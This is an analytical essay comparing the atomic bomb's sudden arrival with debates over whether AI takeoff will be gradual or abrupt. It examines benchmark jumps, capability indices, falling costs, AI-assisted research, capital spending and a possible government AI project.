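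Shah replied that a forecaster with no details still needs a number and can get one from history. If one technology in twenty has made a sudden jump that people care about, the forecast starts at 5% and changes as details come in. He gave the example of estimating whether a stranger named Alice has a fake skeleton in her house. Without knowing anything about her, one can safely put the chance below 10%. If she loves Halloween, the chance goes up a little, and if she runs a haunted house every year, it goes up a lot.

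Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" should raise the estimated chance that the bomb would be a jump, which he had started at about 5%. If new physics were ten times as common among technologies that jump as among those that don't, a probability of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) would rise to about 34% (odds of 10 to 19). He also started at about 5% for AI, but saw no detail that should change the number much. He suspected that Yudkowsky saw general intelligence as different in kind from what neural networks do, which would be the counterpart of new physics. Shah was unconvinced. He pointed out that nobody expects anything special when ordinary bombs first become big enough to demolish a football stadium, and asked why AI should change character when it reaches human level.

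Bensinger said that he had a known phenomenon in mind, human beings, rather than mysterious new physics. Humans can do biochemistry and particle physics, although neither existed in the environment in which their brains evolved. He thought the fair comparison was with a bomb that works somewhat as the Sun does. Once we know that we are inventing a new human, he argued, the base rate for technologies in general no longer applies, just as a person who walks into a bookshop does not worry that most shops don't sell books.

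The history of the bomb supports Bensinger's view of what to do once a mechanism is known. During the war, some Manhattan Project physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They answered by calculating how fast burning air would lose energy, and the sizes of earlier explosions were of no use to them. But nobody could have done that calculation in 1800, and AGI forecasters are closer to the position of scientists in 1800 than in 1942, because they have no theory for predicting an AI's impact from a description of it.

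Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also took part, proposed a middle course. He granted that physics and intelligence may have little in common, but argued that past cases can still show how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often they overestimate new technologies. Bensinger's reply is strong for explosives. An easy path to a nuclear bomb may well be more likely than a hard one, but we cannot infer the yield from that. His reply is weaker for AI, where the dispute is partly about which path developers will take, because Ngo's kind of evidence is relevant to that question.

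Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did not see how ignorance of the facts could justify giving a jump in AI more than a 5% chance without justifying the same chance for countless startups with a plausible story about transforming an industry. He mentioned the investor Peter Thiel, whose companies in physical technologies had sometimes made money but, as far as Karnofsky knew, had not come close to achieving their large ambitions.

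By the end, Bensinger and Shah agreed on most points. Shah accepted that new physics would change the forecast, but thought most of the remaining disagreement was over whether AGI involves anything comparable. Nate Soares described it as a difference between two worlds. In Christiano's world, researchers already have the basic insights, and AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' aeroplane was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that made deep learning famous. In Yudkowsky's, large insights are still missing, and progress will be quick once somebody finds them.

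### Is general intelligence new in kind?

The main evidence that AI is new in kind comes from evolution. Brains grew for hundreds of millions of years with modest results, and then one species went from tools to spaceships. Astral Codex Ten notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step led to the conquest of the world. The blog also applies the timescale of evolution to AI, in a deliberately forced comparison. Seven million years separate chimpanzees from humans, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year, which would leave no time for world output to double over four years first.

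Christiano called the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for an abrupt takeoff, but still a weak one. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make their descendants much better at both, whereas companies will constantly select AI for usefulness. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. When the firm finally opens a sales department, its sales leap, but only because it had overlooked something obvious.

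Yudkowsky replied that the explanation doesn't change the important fact, which is that a fairly small number of genetic changes turned a brain that was good at a chimpanzee's tasks into one that could handle nuclear engineering. Designs that generalise so widely must therefore be close to designs that don't. Christiano thought the special step came earlier, since chimpanzees are already exceptionally clever animals. Brain size has also grown faster and faster in both primates and birds, which suggests a long acceleration leading up to humans.

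Neither side has anything like the calculation Meitner used to find the energy released by fission. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for a human brain and a chimpanzee's, so comparing the two brains supports the idea of a jump in AI but doesn't show how large it would be or when it would happen.

### The explosives parable

A fictional dialogue on LessWrong sets the argument in the late nineteenth century. A Gradualist and a Catastrophist discuss the danger from future "Uncontrollable Super-Powerful Explosives". The Sun, the one known example of something far more powerful than gunpowder, stands in for human intelligence. The dialogue's author explained in the comments that readers should forget that nuclear weapons exist and ask which arguments were reasonable at the time. The author wrote that we are in the same position with AI, because we have no clear theory of what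 makes humans so capable and no direct evidence of a coming jump.

One critic objected that the example is cherry-picked, since a Catastrophist of that era could have argued just as confidently that everybody would soon have a personal jetpack or travel routinely to Mars. The author tells readers to set aside what they know about the bomb, but this does not remove the problem. The author chose explosives because the Catastrophist turned out to be right about them, and the same conversation about jetpacks would make the Gradualist look wise.

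Another commenter correctly pointed out that the Sun has a very low power density, so it is no evidence that anyone could release such energy in a burst. Per kilogram, the Sun gives off several thousand times less heat than a human body.

The Sun's age is a better clue. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that a Sun made of burning coal would last only about 5,000 years. If it had shone for 100 million years, as many geologists wanted, each kilogram had already given off more than 100,000 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. But the leading physicists thought the Sun got its heat by slowly shrinking under its own gravity, which needed no new physics and could have kept it shining for tens of millions of years. So a careful Catastrophist could have pointed to a real anomaly, though opponents had a respectable explanation for it. Shah allowed for this in his exchange with Bensinger, saying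 that people in 1800 who knew the Sun could not be an ordinary fire would have had reason to raise their estimate.

### Factories and copies

Some of the people who replied to Christiano's essay on the bomb rejected the comparison with AI because software is so easy to reproduce. A finished program can be copied in moments, while the American arsenal took years to build. One of them added that refining fissile material was the main bottleneck, and that the bomb would have arrived even more abruptly without it. This makes the bomb a conservative example for anyone who expects a jump in AI. However, every running copy of a large model needs expensive chips, which limits how many copies a developer can run. Another commenter said that an AI still has to move atoms to do real harm, although someone replied that it could do plenty of harm by moving electrons.

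Christiano himself noted that information technology can change much faster than the large-scale manufacturing behind the bomb. He compared the four-year American lead with the roughly 20 years the economy then took to double, so the lead lasted about a fifth of a doubling. If the same proportion held during an AI takeoff, the lead would be under ten months in an economy that doubled every four years, and about ten weeks in one that doubled every year. The bomb is not evidence that the proportion would hold, but it is a reason not to be reassured by a lead of only weeks or months.

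### A bet, and a reading from after 2025

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question on which they gave different odds. Astral Codex Ten reported that Yudkowsky thought it more likely that an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

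When an event happens that one forecaster thought twice as likely as the other did, the odds that the first has the better view should double. Somebody who had thought the two equally credible would now favor the first by two to one. That is a modest shift, and it is weak evidence about chain reactions, since steady progress that was faster than Christiano expected would have settled the bet the same way.

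A more direct challenge to the gradual view came from a LessWrong contributor writing after the appearance of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Christiano had predicted that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world that was already in turmoil, and that the step from 50% annual growth to 100% would probably take years. The contributor observed that the world is clearly not in that state yet. Anyone who thinks that takeoff has begun, or expects it very soon, is therefore describing what Christiano would call a fast one. (The contributor expected neither.)

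This is right about Christiano's description but not quite about his formal test, which counts a takeoff as gradual if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Three years of ordinary 3% growth followed by a year of 83% growth would double output in four years. If output then doubled in the fifth year, the takeoff would pass the test, although hardly anyone living through it would call it gradual.

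## The same tests applied to AI in 2025 and 2026

The questions that separated the bomb's sudden changes from its gradual ones, about performance, cost, thresholds and spending, also apply to recent AI progress.

### A leap on one benchmark

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of machine reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. The best AI model at launch scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the model "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

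| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 1 to 199 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 1 to 12 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 1 to 2.3 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

Measured in odds, Astra's step, the last in the table, was the smallest of the three. It looks the largest because it crosses the middle of the percentage scale. Scores on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between, so researchers often convert them to odds. The first step multiplied the odds by 17, the second by 5 and the third by 4. The odds are only a rough guide, since the score also rewards solving a game in few moves.

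Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents the game to the model and controls what it remembers between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9%, and 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses.

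Earlier models gained from better harnesses too. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solves all six levels of a game in which no model had passed the first level with the official harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness. If that is right, a model released in July could already finish almost the whole test, and the leap to 99.9% owed as much to the software around the models as to Astra.

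The method that AI Impacts used for explosives is of little use here. Between March and late July, the record rose at a rate of about 75 to 90 percentage points a year, which puts Astra's 62.7% three or four months ahead of trend, but that trend had lasted only four months. Designers also build new tests from problems that current models fail, so the record starts near zero and any success looks abrupt.

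ARC Prize did find one pattern that resembles a threshold. Once a model "understands" how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could finish. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. A small gain in the ability to work out rules can therefore turn many failures into near-perfect results at once. But ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

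### The broader index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It covers a longer period and a wider range of tests, so it is better for detecting a discontinuity.

In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3.0 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1-mini reached 136.6, the largest single step since GPT-4. o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At the earlier rate, the 6.6-point gain would have taken 2.2 years. It took less than three months, so o1-mini was about 2.0 years ahead of the trend.

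Other ways of drawing the trend make the jump smaller.

| Trend before September 2024 | Points a year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First record to last, from GPT-4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, with GPT-4 at the bottom of its 90% interval | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| Epoch AI's longer series, which starts in December 2021 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Epoch AI's line through the non-reasoning models | 6 | 0.6 |

OpenAI followed o1-mini with o1, which scored 142.7 that December. If the two models count as one jump from the June record, o1 was about 3.7 years ahead of the earlier trend, using the slowest rate in the table. AI Impacts requires ten years for a moderate discontinuity, and the atomic bomb was 6,800 years ahead.

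A model released in September 2024 would have needed a score of about 161 to be ten years ahead of trend, and no model scored that high until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The index now rises faster, by about 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be more than 140 points, about four times the whole gain since GPT-4. A model only three years ahead of trend would bring more progress in a day than the field made between March 2023 and June 2026. AI Impacts would not count that as a discontinuity, but almost everyone affected would call it abrupt. Because AI moves so quickly, a jump of only a few years is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it was for explosives.

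The data have other weaknesses. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130. If GPT-4's score was 130, the best score did not rise at all before o1-mini, so the method gives no finite answer. Epoch AI also sets the scale arbitrarily, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Doubling every score would not matter, since the method divides points by points per year. But nobody knows whether ten points near the bottom represent as much improvement as ten near the top, or which score would correspond to an AI that transforms the economy.

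The clearest change in 2024 was that progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also found that METR's time horizon started growing 40% faster in October 2024. METR, which tests AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Some of the other measures in Epoch AI's test of four also showed a break when reasoning models appeared. In the AI Impacts collection, such changes of pace usually came with a discontinuity, but the index had only a small step when its pace nearly doubled.

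Rivals also caught up quickly. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, passed o1-mini's score four months after o1-mini came out, and Google passed o1 in March 2025, three and a half months after o1 came out. The first atomic bomb gave the United States a lead of four years.

Astra, which ARC Prize considered a step change, barely stands out on this index of many tests. Epoch AI scored it at 167 in September 2026, 4.5 points above the previous record. The trend since o1-mini would have given a gain of about 3.5 points, so Astra was less than a month ahead of the trend.

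### What a given ability costs

Developers usually charge for AI by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because reasoning models may use many thousands of tokens on a question that an older model answered, perhaps wrongly, in a few hundred.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price at the time. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering, though they had only 19 models for software engineering. Among the models that gave the best results for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It fell almost half as fast when they included every model. After removing the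 effects of cheaper chips and stronger competition, they attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

An Epoch AI article of September 2026 gives an even higher estimate in its subtitle, "The price is falling 13x year over year". The underlying study compares models, reasoning settings and token limits to find the cheapest way to reach each level of performance.

Prices fell much more slowly across the market as a whole. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token for a given quality fell by about 40% a year, or between 29% and 59% depending on how Zhu handled errors in the scale. The prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. The rest of the decline came mostly from new models that were better but cost about as much as the old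 ones. In the first seven months of 2026, the price for a given quality did not fall.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach each performance level | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, per token | Posted prices for a given quality, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
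| Zhu, per completed task | Posted price times tokens used | April 2025 to July 2026 | No clear rise or fall |

The last row is consistent with the first two. Zhu had token counts from only one date, July or August 2026, and applied them to all earlier months, so the series could not show whether models were using fewer tokens for the same work. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models in the Epoch AI study's set of cheapest options. Zhu withdrew a result for completed tasks that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. For now, the best evidence that completed work is getting rapidly cheaper comes from a favourable group of models, those that someone choosing only on price would buy.

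Zhu also removed six benchmarks that models may have seen during training. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline shrank to around 30% a year. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the distances between models. This is also a reason for caution about the years-ahead figures, which depend entirely on those distances.

The best models, meanwhile, have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held the cost constant, performance on the science questions improved only about half as fast. Toby Ord argues that costs like these will persist and slow the growth in computing power that has driven AI. Epoch AI replied that they can be significant in the short run, but that the cost of a given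 level of ability soon drops. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising costs to longer tasks. It estimates that on the longest tasks current frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate, they cost roughly 3% as much as a person.

A price that falls five- to tenfold a year halves every four or five months, while the average cost of early nuclear weapons per ton of TNT equivalent halved about once a year. Zhu found that half of the decline in token prices came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. Each of those months brought, on average, four or five months' worth of the usual decline, so neither was much of a jump.

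Unlike the bomb, AI is also sold in cheaper, weaker versions. A company that can't afford the best model can use one that was near the top a year earlier.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

AI developers say their own models already do much of the work of improving AI, which is the first ingredient of Yudkowsky's chain reaction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can automate a major component of AI research and development, speeding up everyone who works on it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to rate the work. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

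Outside measurements show a smaller effect. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The share of working days on which they added a piece of code that represented very high effort rose from about 2% in spring 2025 to about 8% a year later. The rise suggests that AI helped, but producing more code is only part of research. In October 2026 Epoch AI answered the question of whether AI could automate AI research with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

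AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents a paper by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that tested agents on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases is a small sample, and the original authors may have been hard to satisfy because they knew their own findings. Still, the agents failed at judging what a result was worth, and large amounts of code do not replace that part of research.

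The same article explains why unfinished automation may speed up research only slightly. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. The table uses s = 100.

| Share of the work that AI does 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
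|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

The first row uses Anthropic's figure as an illustration, although leading a piece of work is not the same as doing it 100 times faster. Under the formula, most of the gain comes at the end, though there is no sudden threshold. Moving from 90% to 99% automation speeds up research by more than all the earlier automation combined. Slow progress now could therefore be followed by rapid change if the last human tasks are automated at about the same time. If automating them takes several years, research will speed up over several years too.

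The capabilities index is a crude way to check whether feedback has already changed the pace. The record rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. It rose by 14.9 a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or almost 16 if Astra is included. If k had risen to 0.5 during this period, AI would have doubled the output of human research, and the pace should have risen noticeably unless something else had held it back.

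*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that staff at AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If staff more than doubles each year but the yearly gain in points stays the same, each point is probably getting harder to earn, and AI could be supplying some of the extra effort. The straight line therefore suggests that feedback has not yet outpaced the rising difficulty, but it doesn't show how strong the feedback is.

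METR's time horizon shows a similar pattern. By Clark's account, it rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. It therefore grew eightfold, tenfold and ninefold in successive years. A chain reaction with a rising k should make the yearly multiple grow, but so far it has stayed about the same. By early 2026 the time horizon had doubled again to about 12 hours, but it was too early in the year to compare that gain with the yearly ones.

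Two limits would also slow the feedback. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might be held up by the difficulty of dividing a problem among themselves and combining their answers. The other limit is chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an estimate that algorithms became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only about 2.6 from changes that would have helped at any scale. If this is right, an AI improving its own algorithms on a fixed supply of chips would soon run short of gains. But other estimates in the paper are much higher, and it gives this one only a sixth of the weight in its average.

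### Spending

Christiano expected heavy investment in AI to make jumps rarer, and companies are now investing heavily. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to *Tom's Hardware*. That is about 2.3% of an American economy of roughly $32 trillion, more than five times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. It is also enough to cover the project's entire cost, about $36 billion in today's money, every two and a half weeks. However, the planned spending includes data centres abroad and buildings unrelated to AI.

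Capital spending is already $725 billion a year, so nobody could repeat the 120-fold surge in spending that produced the bomb. The same rise today would bring it to $87 trillion a year, nearly three times the whole American economy. If capital spending kept growing at 77% a year, it would rise between five- and sixfold in three years, which is very fast but would give investors and governments plenty of time to notice. A jump like AlphaGo's is therefore much less likely for general-purpose AI than it was for Go.

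A jump from a new method is still possible, as it was for explosives. Most of the money in AI goes into chips and buildings for one broad approach. If somebody found a far better way to use them, the equipment would already exist, whereas the Manhattan Project had to build its factories after physicists had the idea. Large budgets could therefore make a jump from a new idea happen faster. Reasoning models are a small example, since they ran on chips that the firms already owned and rivals copied the method within months.

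### A government project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US try to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order is narrower than the Commission's proposal. It directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, using government data and the national laboratories' supercomputers, and it cannot provide new money by itself.

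The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $134 billion a year today, less than a fifth of what the four firms planned to spend in 2026. Money alone would therefore not produce a surge. A state project could change more by pooling everyone's chips to train one model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such a project, with spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, could train a model with roughly 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4 by the end of 2027. That would be about two years sooner than otherwise expected.

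A two-year lead would be a small discontinuity by AI Impacts' standards, but it could be a long lead in practice. On the index, rivals took three or four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models. Two years of progress at the current pace is 28 points, more than the gain from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Pooling the chips would also remove the rivals that now sell slightly weaker models, because those firms would be working on the project. Whether outsiders could follow would depend on how many chips other countries had and how well the project kept its methods secret.
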